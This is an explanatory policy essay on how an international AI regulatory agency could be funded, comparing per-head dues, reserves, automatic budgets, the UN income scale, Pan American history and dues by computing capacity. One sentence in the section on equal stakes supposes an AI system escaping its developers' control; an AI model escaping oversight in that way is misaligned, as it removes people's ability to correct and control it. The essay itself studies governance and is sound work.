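# Funding an International AI Agency: Dues by Population, Reserves and Budgets That Renew Automatically

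## How international agencies are funded and what this proposal would change

An international agency is an organisation that governments create by treaty to do a job none of them can do well alone, such as inspecting nuclear sites or allocating radio frequencies. It has no taxpayers, so it relies on contributions from governments and others, usually made year by year, to pay for salaries, offices and inspections. The rules for collecting this money affect how freely the agency's officials can act.

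Researchers, company executives and politicians have proposed an international agency to regulate artificial intelligence. Funding it is one of the harder problems, because the agency will sometimes rule against the states that pay for it, and those states can cut off its money in response. One possible design has three parts. Every member owes dues in proportion to its population. The agency keeps a reserve for shortfalls or emergencies, which members can release only by a supermajority vote, such as two thirds. If members fail to adopt a new budget, last year's budget continues without a further vote.

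As of December 2026, no global body both regulates AI and charges compulsory dues. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two new United Nations AI bodies. One, a scientific panel of 40 experts, presented its first report in July, and its co-chairs declined to recommend any policy. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brought all 193 member states to Geneva for two days that month and has a mandate for only one more session. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a commission of heads of state and chief executives, and the United States and China announced a separate AI dialogue in September, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. The European Union does regulate AI, but only for its own market. The World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative of July 2026, comes closest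 on funding, since its treaty provides for annual dues (Magliveras, 2026). But Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) presents it as a platform for cooperation that will put no unnecessary limits on members' AI development.

### Where the money comes from

Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, divides the income of international organisations into three sources. The first is dues, which treaties call assessed contributions and which member states are legally obliged to pay. A table called the scale of assessments sets each member's percentage of the budget. Dues are the steadiest source but the hardest to secure in negotiations, because governments dislike recurring expenses they don't directly control.

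Some agencies depend on voluntary contributions, which a state, company or foundation chooses to make and may stop. By Curl's figures, these contributions provide over 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's (WHO) annual budget, and they provided 95 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's budget in 2024. Donors often earmark the money, restricting it to a stated purpose, and the agency's staff then spend part of their time raising funds and reporting to donors.

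The third source is earned income, which rarely pays for a whole organisation. The International Organization for Standardization got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of its standards, and the ITU covered 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget with publication sales, filing fees and similar charges.

Most agencies can draw on more than one source of funding, and a founding treaty can provide for all of them. The statute that UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, drafted for a new advisory centre lists members' contributions, service fees and voluntary contributions, then addresses members that default. The UN's plans for AI rely heavily on voluntary contributions. A UN report on paying for AI capacity-building proposes voluntary options, and Guterres (2026), the UN Secretary-General, has promoted a Global Fund on AI that aims to raise $3 billion.

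### Why a regulator needs steadier money than a forum

Gifts may suit a body that only talks or advises. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, distinguish two kinds of institution. One is a commission that builds expert consensus on AI's opportunities and risks. The other is a governance organisation that sets international standards, helps states apply them and possibly monitors compliance. A government that dislikes a commission's report can ignore it, so it has little reason to try to cut the commission's budget. It has more reason to cut the budget of an organisation that can find its laboratories in breach of the rules or order them to stop training a model, because those decisions are much harder to ignore.

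A few states have the most to lose from such an order. Tanner and colleagues, citing the UN panel's work, report that the United States holds roughly 75 per cent and China 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. These two countries would also pay the largest dues under most scales based on national income. Curl expects that any decision that seems to shift the balance of power towards one of them will upset the other, and concludes that an AI agency should be able to perform its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution.

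There is less direct evidence that funding influences agencies' decisions than the argument suggests. Curl's main example is the WHO, which some observers thought was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. This is a suspicion about motives, and a cautious agency with secure funding might have moved just as slowly. Agencies' dependence on their funders is easier to document. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that all UN activity depends on member states' money, above all that of the United States. It also questions whether the UN's new AI initiatives are financially sustainable after an American order to reassess membership of international organisations.

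Protected funding would make it harder for governments to discipline an agency that wastes money or exceeds its mandate, because they could no longer cut its budget. Some may prefer not to join at all if they must give up this power, and Ho and colleagues already count the difficulty of getting states to participate among the main obstacles to a governance organisation. Governments can also control an agency by vetoing its decisions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty built around the United States and China in which either country can veto decisions of the technical body that would run the inspections, so secure income would do little to make that body independent.

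### What an AI agency would cost

How much money needs protecting depends on what the agency does. Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 existing organisations and used them to estimate a rough annual range for each function an AI agency might have. The budgets run from about $10 million a year for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to the $3 billion that states spend on the International Space Station. The functions come from *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos's review of 49 proposals for new AI institutions.

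| Function | Estimated cost per year | What bears on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | $5M–$50M | AI changes faster than climate science, so reports must appear more often and volunteers may not suffice |
| Political coordination | $50M–$500M | Disagreement between states is a bigger obstacle than money |
| Enforcing standards | $50M–$500M | Many developers to check, unless rules cover only the most capable models or the hardware |
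| Managing systemic risk and crises | $100M–$1B | Different sectors need different responses |
| Joint research | $1B–$10B | Computing power and scarce talent |
| Sharing benefits | $1B–$10B | Poorer regions may need infrastructure such as reliable internet access |

The ranges are wide, mostly spanning a factor of ten, and they describe organisations that don't work on AI. Curl also warns against assuming that a larger budget would fix an agency's problems. He thinks political feasibility is probably a larger barrier than funding for a body that enforces standards.

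The estimates date from October 2024, and the AI industry has grown a lot since then. Newer figures are scarce and mostly national. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models and helps develop standards, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the readiness tasks that the government's AI Action Plan gives it. An agency that did comparable work for the whole world and also inspected data centres would plausibly need several times $84 million, although it could save money by leaving much of the testing to national institutes.

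The mandate could also be far heavier than any in Curl's comparison, and could require a kind of inspectorate that nobody has run for computing. *An International Agreement* would put every cluster of more than 16 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) into declared facilities open to inspection, have governments update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days, and require on-site inspectors to approve all but the smaller training runs.

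An agency with a budget of $500 million a year, the top of Curl's range for enforcing standards, would cost about six US cents per person across a world population of about 8.3 billion. The $500 million budget is a round number for working through examples, and a strict treaty might well cost more.

### One budget year

Suppose this agency's financial year runs from January to December. In the preceding spring its secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general, works out how many inspectors it will need for the coming year, and what evaluations and computing. By summer it sends members a proposal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, plans two years at a time. Its proposal, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), went to print in July 2025, about six months before the two-year period began.

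Members then bargain and vote. Many agencies split this step between a small council and a full assembly. Under *Article III* of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a council of 15 states likewise recommends the budget, and a conference in which each party has one vote adopts it.

Once the conference adopts a $500 million budget, the secretariat bills members according to the scale of assessments. A member with a 2 per cent share owes $10 million. If payment is due at the end of January, some members will pay on time, others will wait for their parliaments, whose financial years may begin in April or October, and a few will not pay. The agency spends about $42 million a month while it waits for the money.

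This sequence can break at three points, and people who speak of an agency "losing its funding" may mean any of them.

If members fail to agree on a budget, the secretariat has no total from which to calculate their bills and, depending on the treaty, may have no authority to spend. How likely this is depends on the voting rules. Under *An International Agreement*, the executive council (at first just the United States and China) adopts the budget by consensus, so any council member can block it.

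An agency may also pass a budget that no one is legally obliged to fund. This is normal for an agency funded by donations, since a donor who does not renew a grant breaks no obligation. Dues create a debt, and Magliveras notes that founding treaties customarily keep such obligations in force after a member withdraws. But a state that leaves owes nothing for later years. For members that stay, the duty to pay is effective only if non-payment has consequences. For example, the UN suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023, and the ITU pauses benefits such as technical assistance for members in arrears.

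Members may also fail to pay on time, even when the budget has been adopted and every member has a binding duty to pay. Dues that remain unpaid after the deadline are called arrears, and they have left the UN short of cash. In the example agency, suppose that a member with a 20 per cent share withholds its $100 million while everyone else pays in January. Spending at the planned rate, the agency runs out of money in the third week of October. A member may miss its payments without being hostile to the agency. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece could not pay for both its own research institutes and its fees to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, so CERN suspended the fees for a time. CERN had enough money to wait, but an agency with no reserves could not have made that offer.

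### What each part of the design does

If members don't adopt a new budget, the automatic continuing budget lets the agency keep spending at last year's level. States angered by a decision would then need enough votes to pass a smaller budget, whereas without the rule they need only block the next one, which takes a single state under consensus. The rule also has to renew the dues members owe. If they owe nothing until they vote, the agency has permission to spend $500 million but no legal claim to collect it.

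Dues in proportion to population only partly address the duty to pay. Compulsory dues on any scale would create that duty, but a population formula leaves little room for haggling, since head counts change slowly. An American refusal to pay would also cost the agency far less than under an income-based scale, because the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. The largest bills would go to India and China. A state that objects to its share can still leave.

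The reserve covers late or missing dues. In the example above, $100 million in the bank would have carried the agency from October to the end of December. The supermajority rule keeps members from spending the fund in ordinary times, but it also lets a minority block its release when the agency needs it. In an agency of 150 members with a two-thirds rule, release takes 100 votes, so 51 states can block it, even in a year when an ally of theirs has stopped paying because of a ruling. If the member in the example withheld its dues for a second year, the reserve would already be spent and the agency would need another $100 million.

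No published proposal for an AI agency appears to combine these parts, although each part is already known. Curl remarks that proposals for AI organisations often neglect funding, and the detailed ones support this. *Article III* makes all parties pay dues on a scale derived from the UN's, with a minimum and maximum share for any member, and invites voluntary contributions for safety research. *An International Agreement* collects dues only from members of its executive council. Neither draft's funding clauses include a reserve or a rule for a year without a budget. Other proposals would begin with private money. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* looks to foundations, and cknoll (2026), in *An IAEA for AI*, asks the AI company Anthropic for about $1 billion, to be held in escrow until enough other contributors join. The escrow resembles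 a reserve, but its purpose is to protect the first giver from paying alone.

Curl's principles come closest to this proposal. He wants compulsory dues that can cover the core functions, and enough money in reserve for a member in trouble to pay late. But he would not set the dues by population. The International Maritime Organization charges its members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges by their share of trade. Curl takes both as models for AI because states that gain more from the organisation pay more towards it.

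## The case for charging every country the same amount per person

Per-head dues need only one number from each country. The agency divides its budget by the total population of its members, and each member pays the resulting amount for every one of its inhabitants:

*member's dues = budget × (member's population ÷ population of all members)*

The United Nations projects a world population of about 8.30 billion for 2026, including 1.48 billion people in India, 1.41 billion in China and 349 million in the United States. If every country joined the $500 million example agency, India would owe $89 million, China $85 million and the United States $21 million. If India or China stays out and the agency still needs the full $500 million, the other members' bills rise.

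| | All countries join | India stays out | China stays out | Both stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per person | 6.0 cents | 7.3 cents | 7.3 cents | 9.2 cents |
| India | $89.0M | – | $107.2M | – |
| China | $85.1M | $103.5M | – | – |
| United States | $21.0M | $25.6M | $25.3M | $32.3M |
| Nigeria | $14.6M | $17.8M | $17.6M | $22.4M |
| Burundi | $0.89M | $1.08M | $1.07M | $1.36M |
| Switzerland | $0.54M | $0.66M | $0.65M | $0.83M |

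If India stayed out, every other member's bill would rise by 22 per cent. If India and China both stayed out, the increase would be 53 per cent. If only the United States stayed out, the others would pay about 4 per cent more.

The agency could instead fix the charge at 6 cents and spend only what that raises. Members would then know their bills years ahead and not have to pay the shares of absent countries. But without India and China the agency would collect only about $326 million, and it would have to cut its inspections to match.

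### Equal stakes and equal payments

If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen, or if a system escaped its developers' control, people in Burundi would be at least as exposed as people in Switzerland. An agency that reduces these risks gives everyone roughly the same protection, so it seems fair for everyone to contribute the same amount. Curl's principle that states should pay more if they gain more from the organisation also supports equal dues per person, if the gain is safety and each life counts equally.

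An equal stake gives people an equal claim to protection, but it leaves open how they should divide the cost. Everyone in a city has the same interest in being protected from fire, yet most cities pay for their fire brigades with taxes that rise with income or property. Countries also differ in how much of the danger they create. Burundi has no frontier AI company, and a Burundian might reasonably ask why she should pay as much as a Californian to have Californian laboratories inspected.

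If defenders of per-head dues appeal to equality between countries, their argument supports a different formula, in which every state pays the same sum. With 193 members, the example agency would then charge India and Tuvalu about $2.6 million each. Per-head dues treat people, rather than states, as equals, and would charge Tuvalu less than $600.

### Keeping any one payer from dominating

A member that pays a large part of the budget can expect officials to listen to it. In an early debate in the United Nations budget committee, a speaker argued that no member should pay a dominant share, because it might then have too much influence. The speaker added that the organisation should not depend too heavily on any one member for money.

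Per-head dues go a long way towards this for rich countries, since all the rich democracies together would pay less than India.

Under this formula, India would still provide 17.8 per cent of the money and China 17.0 per cent. China is also one of the two countries that the agency would most need to inspect, so the formula removes American financial leverage but keeps most of China's. A ceiling of 10 per cent per member would help, because India and China would then owe only $50 million each. But the other members would have to make up the difference. Their charge would rise to 7.4 cents per person, which would increase Burundi's bill, for example, by 23 per cent.

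Whether dues based on population spread the cost depends on who the members are. They did not spread it in the Americas in the 1940s, because the United States had about half the region's people and so paid about half the dues.

### Votes and payments

Per-head dues suit an assembly that weights votes by population. India would have 17.8 per cent of the votes and pay the same share of the budget. No member could complain that it had too little say for what it paid, and none could buy extra influence through its dues.

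Most international agencies, like the conference in *Article III*, give each state one vote instead. India would pay $89 million and Tuvalu a few hundred dollars, yet each would have one vote. The 97 least populous UN members are a majority but have less than 5 per cent of the world's people, so they could pass a budget and leave others to pay at least 95 per cent of it. Very small contributors can form a majority under many scales, including those based on income, but per-head dues would put some of the world's poorer countries among those paying for what the majority wants.

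An organisation can count population in its votes without charging dues by population. In the Council of the European Union, an ordinary decision needs the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's people. The EU still collects the largest part of its revenue in proportion to national income.

### Whether population is as easy to measure as it looks

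A scale based on income gives governments much more to haggle over than one based on population. The Pan American Health Organization has published the method that experts recommended for calculating dues in the Organization of American States, the region's main political body. The method averages gross national income over periods of three and six years, makes an allowance for debt, and applies an 80 per cent adjustment for countries with income per person below the median. A finance ministry can dispute each of these steps and the choice of exchange rate.

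Head counts are simpler, but they can still be disputed. India, which would pay the most, last completed a census in 2011 and will not finish another until 2027. Nigeria's last census was in 2006. In 2022 an unpublished UN study suggested that Papua New Guinea might have 17 million people, when the official figure was about 9 million. Its dues would be about $1.0 million based on the study's figure and a little over half that based on the official one.

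Governments would have some reason to underreport their populations, but the savings would be small. If India understated its population by 5 per cent, it would save less than $4 million a year. Governments also have domestic reasons to push counts up, since many countries distribute parliamentary seats and public money by population. A treaty could remove most of the incentive to underreport by naming one outside source, such as the UN's estimates, and fixing the date on which the secretariat must take the figures from it.

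Disputed territory is harder to deal with. Taiwan, for example, has about 23 million people and makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its dues would be only about $1.4 million, but if the agency added Taiwan's people to China's bill or charged Taiwan separately, it would seem to be ruling on sovereignty. If it left them out of the total, it would exempt a place that it would very much want to inspect.

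Population changes would also shift the burden towards poorer countries over time. The UN projects that the Democratic Republic of the Congo will grow from about 116 million people in 2026 to 218 million in 2050, while China shrinks to 1.26 billion. If the budget stayed at $500 million, the Congo's bill would rise from $7.0 million to $11.3 million and China's would fall from $85 million to $65 million. Treasuries could plan for such slow changes, but the Congo would pay more because it had more children to feed and teach, whether or not it had become richer.

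### Why the American bodies gave up population quotas

Governments in the Americas divided shared costs by population for more than half a century. In 1890 they set up a small office in Washington to publish commercial information. The United States advanced the office's budget, which was capped at $36,000 a year, and the republics then shared the cost in proportion to their populations. The office became the Pan American Union in 1910, according to *United States-Latin American Relations*, a 1959 study published for the US Senate.

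The Pan American Sanitary Bureau, the public health office that later became PAHO, was funded the same way. Article 60 of the Pan American Sanitary Code required governments to share its costs on the same basis as the Union's, according to PAHO's *Scale of Assessed Contributions for 2024–2025* (2023). By 1947 they were paying 40 cents a year per thousand inhabitants. That autumn they agreed to raise the quota to one dollar from January 1948, as recorded in PAHO's *I Directing Council of the Pan American Health Organization* (1947). They also added a voluntary quota based on each country's economic capacity, to get more from members that could afford it.

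A third body, the Inter-American Institute of Agricultural Sciences, did research and teaching from a field headquarters in Turrialba, Costa Rica. Its founding treaty, the Pan American Union's *Convencion sobre el Instituto Interamericano de Ciencias Agricolas* (1944), set members' quotas in proportion to population, using the latest official statistics that the Union held on 1 July each year. It capped each quota at one dollar per thousand inhabitants. The members' representatives had to approve the quotas unanimously, and exceeding the cap required their unanimous recommendation and then the consent of every government. Even if all 21 American republics had joined in 1944, the cap would have kept the Institute's dues below $300,000 a year, and by 1958 inflation had cut the dollar's purchasing power by nearly 40 per cent.

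All three bodies eventually adopted the principle of ability to pay, under which dues follow national income, with relief for poorer states. The Union changed first, in 1948, when the American governments founded the OAS, made the Union its secretariat and instructed the OAS Council to take ability to pay into account when setting quotas.

Article 60 then applied the new basis to the Bureau. In October 1949 its members split the 1950 budget according to the schedule the OAS Council had adopted, as PAHO's *III Directing Council of the Pan American Health Organization* shows.

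The Institute's board did not adopt the Union's scale until 18 May 1962, because the Institute's formula was in a treaty. Governments had to negotiate an amending protocol, which they opened for signature on 1 December 1958, according to the U.S. Senate's *Protocol of amendment to convention on Inter-American Institute of Agricultural Sciences*. Voteview, a database of votes in the US Congress, lists the protocol's purposes as revising the Institute's financing and putting more agricultural experts on its board. Under the OAS's *Protocol of Amendment to the Convention on the Inter-American Institute*, the new quotas would start only after every OAS member had ratified or joined, unless all the parties to the convention agreed to begin sooner.

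The members of the Bureau gave no reason in 1949 beyond Article 60 itself, so we partly have to infer their motives. The need for money was probably a major reason. In January 1947 a regional conference had declared that the Bureau needed a broader programme, more staff, new quarters and a larger budget. According to PAHO's *XII Pan American Sanitary Conference* (1947), the conference also concluded that governments would have to change their contributions to pay for this, although it still referred them to the Union's system.

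The 1950 budget was $1,742,035. The 21 republics then had roughly 300 million people, so the quota of one dollar per thousand inhabitants could raise about $300,000. Covering the whole budget by population would have required about $5.80 per thousand, more than 14 times the quota of early 1947. That would have been a steep increase for the poorer republics, and the United States was rich enough to pay more. For decades afterwards it paid about two thirds of the OAS budget, well above its share of the population.

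Brazil, the most populous country in Latin America, signed the Institute's convention and protocol together, but attached written conditions. According to the OAS's list of reservations, it refused to accept contributions on an "exclusively demographic criterion" and said it would pay only once the new quotas took effect. It later ratified on the understanding that the board had adopted the Union's scale. India would be in a similar position in an AI agency, with a large population, a modest income per person and a bill large enough to be worth contesting.

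Basing dues on ability to pay did not make members pay on time. PAHO's *Statement of Assessed Contributions Due from Member States* (2026) shows that members still owed about $179 million in June 2026, including some $104 million from earlier years. The change of formula gave the American bodies access to more money but also made them more dependent on one payer.

The history suggests that population quotas are hardest to keep when budgets are large. The American governments kept them while the sums were trivial and dropped them when the work became expensive, and an AI agency's work might well be expensive from the start. Adjusted for inflation, the 1950 charge of $5.80 per thousand people is roughly 8 cents per person today, not far above the 6 cents that the example agency would charge. The 1950 charge weighed more heavily on people in Latin America, though, because their incomes were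 much lower then.

European experience offers a compromise, which is to base dues on both population and what governments can afford. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, considered population alongside government revenue when it drew up its scale in the 1920s. The UN's founders then chose capacity to pay as their main guide. The 1949 statute of the Council of Europe, which promotes human rights and democracy and is separate from the EU, requires ministers to divide common costs by population. The Council's present scale combines population with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year.

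### The burden on poor countries

The main objection to per-head dues is that they are regressive, taking a larger share of a poor person's income than of a rich person's. World Bank estimates for 2023 put national income per person at about $230 in Burundi and $95,000 in Switzerland. A charge of 6 cents per person is 0.026 per cent of the Burundian figure and 0.00006 per cent of the Swiss one, so Burundi would pay about 400 times as much relative to income. It would also pay more in dollars, $890,000 against Switzerland's $540,000, because it has more people.

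Under PAHO's scale for 2024–2025, the United States owes 49.99 per cent of dues, Brazil 12.519 per cent and Haiti 0.044 per cent. If PAHO went back to charging by population, the American share would drop to about a third and Brazil's would rise to about a fifth. Haiti's would rise to just over 1 per cent, increasing its bill about 25-fold. Smaller members of the OAS have resisted much gentler changes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2017 that their reluctance to pay more was one of the obstacles to reforming OAS dues.

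Supporters can fairly reply that, with a budget of $500 million, the dues would be too small to matter to most governments. India would owe $89 million, less than 0.02 per cent of the more than $500 billion its central government spends each year. Burundi's $890,000 would be a real cost, but other members could easily cover it.

The reply depends on the agency staying cheap. At $10 billion a year, the top of Curl's range for joint research or for sharing benefits, the charge would be $1.20 per person. Burundi would owe nearly $18 million, or about half a per cent of its national income, and India would owe $1.8 billion. Those sums are not negligible. If members wanted per-head dues, they would do better to limit them to the inspectorate and fund the costlier programmes another way.

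Exempting the poorest countries would deal with cases like Burundi at little cost. If the exempt countries had a billion people between them, the charge for everyone else would rise from 6.0 to 6.8 cents per person, and the United States would pay about $3 million more. But a country of 100 million people that became slightly richer and crossed the threshold would go from paying nothing to owing almost $7 million. Members could phase in the dues, but they would then need income statistics, and the system would lose some of its simplicity.

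An exemption for the poorest countries also would not help India. Its income per person is about one thirtieth of the American figure, but it would not count among the world's poorest countries, and its bill would rise to $101 million to help cover those that did. Charging India more than four times as much as the United States will be hard to defend in Delhi, even at a few cents per person. It would be hard to defend elsewhere too, because so much of the world's AI computing power is American.

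The most promising reply is to make population one weight among several, as the Council of Europe does. With two measures, the formula is:

*member's share = w × (share of population) + (1 − w) × (share of world income)*

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to population. The United States produces about 26 per cent of world GDP, China about 17 per cent and India about 3.5 per cent. If *w* is one half, so that population and GDP count equally, the American bill on a $500 million budget rises from $21 million to about $75 million and India's falls from $89 million to about $53 million. China's hardly changes, at $84 million, because its shares of world population and world GDP are almost the same.

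An equal mix keeps the American share at about 15 per cent, which is high enough to answer the complaint that rich countries pay too little and low enough that the agency could survive without it for a time. The mix helps very poor countries less than one might expect. Because half the formula would still be based on population, Burundi's bill would fall only by about half, to some $450,000, and the country would also need an exemption.

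Members would also have to agree on *w*, since the idea of equal stakes does not determine its value. Each tenth added to the weight of population would save the United States about $11 million a year and cost India about $7 million. Governments would know these figures before negotiating, so the founders would be wise to write the weight into the treaty. The Institute's experience suggests that they should also let members change it without unanimous consent.

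## The case for charging by national income or by share of the AI industry

Most large international organisations charge richer countries more. The United Nations calculates a scale of dues from national income every three years, and many other bodies copy it to avoid negotiating their own. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), for example, uses the UN's shares to bill its members. An AI agency could do the same, or it could base dues on something closer to its own work, such as the amount of AI computing power in each country.

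### How the United Nations calculates its scale

A committee of 18 experts prepares the United Nations scale of assessments, and the General Assembly adopts it. The main elements of the method, described in the *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), have stayed the same since the 2001–2003 scale.

The calculation starts with gross national income, which is what a country's residents earn at home and abroad. UN statisticians convert each country's figures to dollars, usually at market exchange rates, and average them so that one good or bad year doesn't determine what the country owes. They run the whole calculation twice, with averages over three years and over six, and take the mean of the results. The 2025–2027 scale uses incomes from 2017 to 2022.

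The statisticians then adjust for debt in countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold. They assume that a country repays its foreign debt over eight years, so they subtract an eighth of the debt from its annual income. This step shifts less than one percent of the budget between countries.

Relief for low income per person moves about ten times as much. It goes to countries below the world average, which was about $11,500 over six years and $11,900 over three. The formula is:

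*reduction in share = 80% × (1 − income per person ÷ world average)*

A country whose income per person is half the world average gets 40 per cent off its dues. India, with about $2,100 per person, gets roughly two thirds off. Countries above the average make up the difference, except the United States, whose share will hit the ceiling anyway.

The statisticians then apply the limits. Every member pays at least 0.001 per cent of the budget. Countries on the UN's list of least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent, and no country pays more than 22 per cent. Only the United States reaches the 22 per cent ceiling, and the other members cover what it would otherwise owe above that.

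The table follows four countries through the calculation, in percentages of the budget.

| Stage | United States | China | India | Burundi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members' total income | 24.976 | 18.448 | 3.153 | 0.004 |
| After debt relief | 25.283 | 18.354 | 3.112 | 0.004 |
| After relief for low income per person | 25.283 | 19.319 | 1.052 | 0.001 |
| After the floor and the ceiling for least developed countries | 25.283 | 19.374 | 1.055 | 0.001 |
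| After the 22 per cent ceiling | 22.000 | 20.004 | 1.106 | 0.001 |

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), a resolution, set the shares in the last row for 2025 to 2027. It asks the committee to recommend any changes to the method in time for the session that opens in September 2027, and a new scale is due to start in January 2028. In June 2025, the experts were still considering the scope of any reform, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*.

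### What the scale would charge for an AI agency

If every country joined the $500 million agency and the agency used the UN's shares unchanged, countries' bills would differ greatly from those under per-head dues.

| | Per-head dues | UN scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $21.0M | $110.0M |
| China | $85.1M | $100.0M |
| Japan | $7.4M | $34.7M |
| India | $89.0M | $5.5M |
| Switzerland | $0.54M | $5.1M |
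| Nigeria | $14.6M | $0.75M |
| Burundi | $890,000 | $5,000 |

Charging by the UN scale instead of by population would cut India's dues by 94 per cent and increase the American bill fivefold. China would owe a large amount under either system. A few tiny states would pay more on the UN scale because it sets a minimum payment. Tuvalu, for example, would owe $5,000 instead of less than $600.

The draft treaty in *Article III* would derive its dues from the UN scale but let the executive council of its International Superintelligence Agency set the floor and ceiling by majority vote. The permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and China, would hold five of the council's 15 seats but have no veto.

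The council would therefore have a lot of power over the largest bills. Each percentage point on the ceiling changes the United States' bill by $5 million a year. If the council lowered the ceiling to 10 per cent, the United States and China would owe $50 million each, and other members' bills would rise by about 38 per cent on average. A council can correct a bad ceiling more easily than a treaty conference can, but governments would have to join without knowing the most they might owe.

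The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require only members of its executive council to pay, so the United States and China would at first provide all the compulsory income.

### Fairness and its limits

Charging by national income avoids the main objection to per-head dues. Burundi has about 0.004 per cent of the world's income and pays 0.001 per cent of the UN budget, which is a smaller share of its income than Switzerland pays.

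The scale charges countries in the middle more, and the richest payer less, than its principle suggests. Germany, Japan and Italy each pay about 26 per cent more than their share of world income, because they cover both the relief for poorer countries and the American discount. The United States pays about 12 per cent less than its share. According to a United Nations account of an October 2025 meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, complained that the member responsible for most of the arrears was also the only one to benefit from the ceiling.

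Some of the committee's experts think the relief for low income per person reaches too many countries. Of the 133 countries that received it in the six-year calculation, 106 were middle-income by the World Bank's definition. Others reply that the world average income per person is a sound dividing line and that countries pay more as they grow. The committee has also studied capping each member's share at 20 or 30 per cent above its share of world income, but the experts disagree about whether this would protect fairness or undo the relief.

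The thresholds can make bills jump. China's share of the UN budget rose from 15.3 per cent in the previous scale to 20.0 per cent, although its share of world income rose by less than two percentage points. In the three-year calculation, its income per person had passed the world average, so it lost its discount there and began to pay for other countries' relief. China used to get this relief because of its large population, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome*. In the example agency, the increase would cost China $24 million a year. In the committee's combined figures, China's income per person is $11,683 and the world's is $11,685, so small changes in growth or exchange rates could change its next bill considerably.

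Bangladesh's dues would rise by a larger multiple. The ceiling for least developed countries limits its share to 0.01 per cent of the agency's budget, or $50,000. Without the ceiling it would owe about $840,000, roughly 17 times as much. Per-head dues would be higher still, at over $10 million.

### Measuring income

Income is harder to measure than population, but governments and statisticians have had decades of practice. By 2023, 188 of the UN's 193 members had adopted one of the two most recent international standards for national accounts. The remaining gaps are mostly due to timing. When the committee met in June 2024, only 104 members had supplied income figures for 2022 directly. The statisticians took most of the others from bodies such as the World Bank and estimated 36, usually from official GDP figures.

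Exchange rates cause more trouble. The committee judged that market rates distorted the incomes of Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela, and used rates adjusted for inflation instead. An income scale also still involves disputes about territory. One expert wanted to count the island of Mayotte with the Comoros instead of France, and to change the treatment of Northern Cyprus, Kosovo and several other places, but the other experts refused. The AI agency could avoid these arguments by adopting the UN's finished shares.

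Governments supply much of the income data, so they could understate their income to save on dues, but the savings would be small. If India reported 5 per cent less income, it would save about $400,000 a year. The United States would save nothing even if it understated its income by a tenth, because its share would still be above the ceiling. Understating income also makes a government look weak to its voters and lenders.

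### Dependence on two payers

Under the UN scale, the United States and China would together provide 42 per cent of the agency's money. Under per-head dues, the agency would be almost as dependent on its two largest payers, India and China, which would provide 35 per cent. But the United States is much more likely than India to have its laboratories inspected, and it would pay 22 per cent of the total under the UN scale, compared with 4 per cent under per-head dues.

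The UN's own finances show that a large payer can cause a shortage just by paying late, whatever its motives. On 1 July 2026 the UN's controller told reporters that it had no cash beyond August, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). The United States owed about $2 billion, including debts from earlier years, and China owed about $430 million. China usually pays in instalments and had paid its full dues for 2026 by early September, according to Mosquera's *ONU confirma que China pagó su deuda y que los 725 millones* (2026). An expected American payment of $725 million was still on its way.

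### Charging by activity

Some organisations base members' dues on the activity the organisation oversees. The International Maritime Organization uses shipping tonnage, and the World Trade Organization uses trade. Curl wants an AI organisation to similarly choose a measure that fits its function.

Curl's example is a joint research body that charges each country by the number of its researchers. At CERN, Italians make up 16.1 per cent of personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent, so under this rule Italy would pay more than Germany despite its smaller economy. Curl acknowledges that members might manipulate such a measure, and recommends capping dues and hiring on merit.

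Charging by industry share is harder to justify for an AI regulator. A shipping nation benefits from safe seas and common rules, so it has a clear reason to pay for them. AI inspections benefit everyone who might otherwise be harmed, while the inspected country bears the inconvenience. The better argument for charging a large AI industry is that it creates most of the risk and most of the inspectors' work. Inspectors will spend more time in a country with 100 times as many data centres as another.

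Shipping also shows how dues based on an activity can fall on a country that earns little from it. Owners can register ships almost anywhere, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registered fleets. A tonnage formula therefore results in large bills for countries that together pay less than 0.1 per cent of the UN's regular budget. They can recover the money from registration fees, but the people who profit most from the ships often live elsewhere.

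### Dues by share of computing capacity

For an agency that inspects data centres, the most natural measure is the amount of advanced computing power in each country:

*member's dues = budget × (member's AI computing power ÷ all members' AI computing power)*

Tanner and colleagues cite supercomputer figures that give the United States 75 per cent of computing power and China 15 per cent. If dues followed those shares, the United States would owe $375 million of a $500 million budget, China would owe $75 million, and all the other members together would owe $50 million. Burundi would probably owe nothing, unless the treaty set a minimum.

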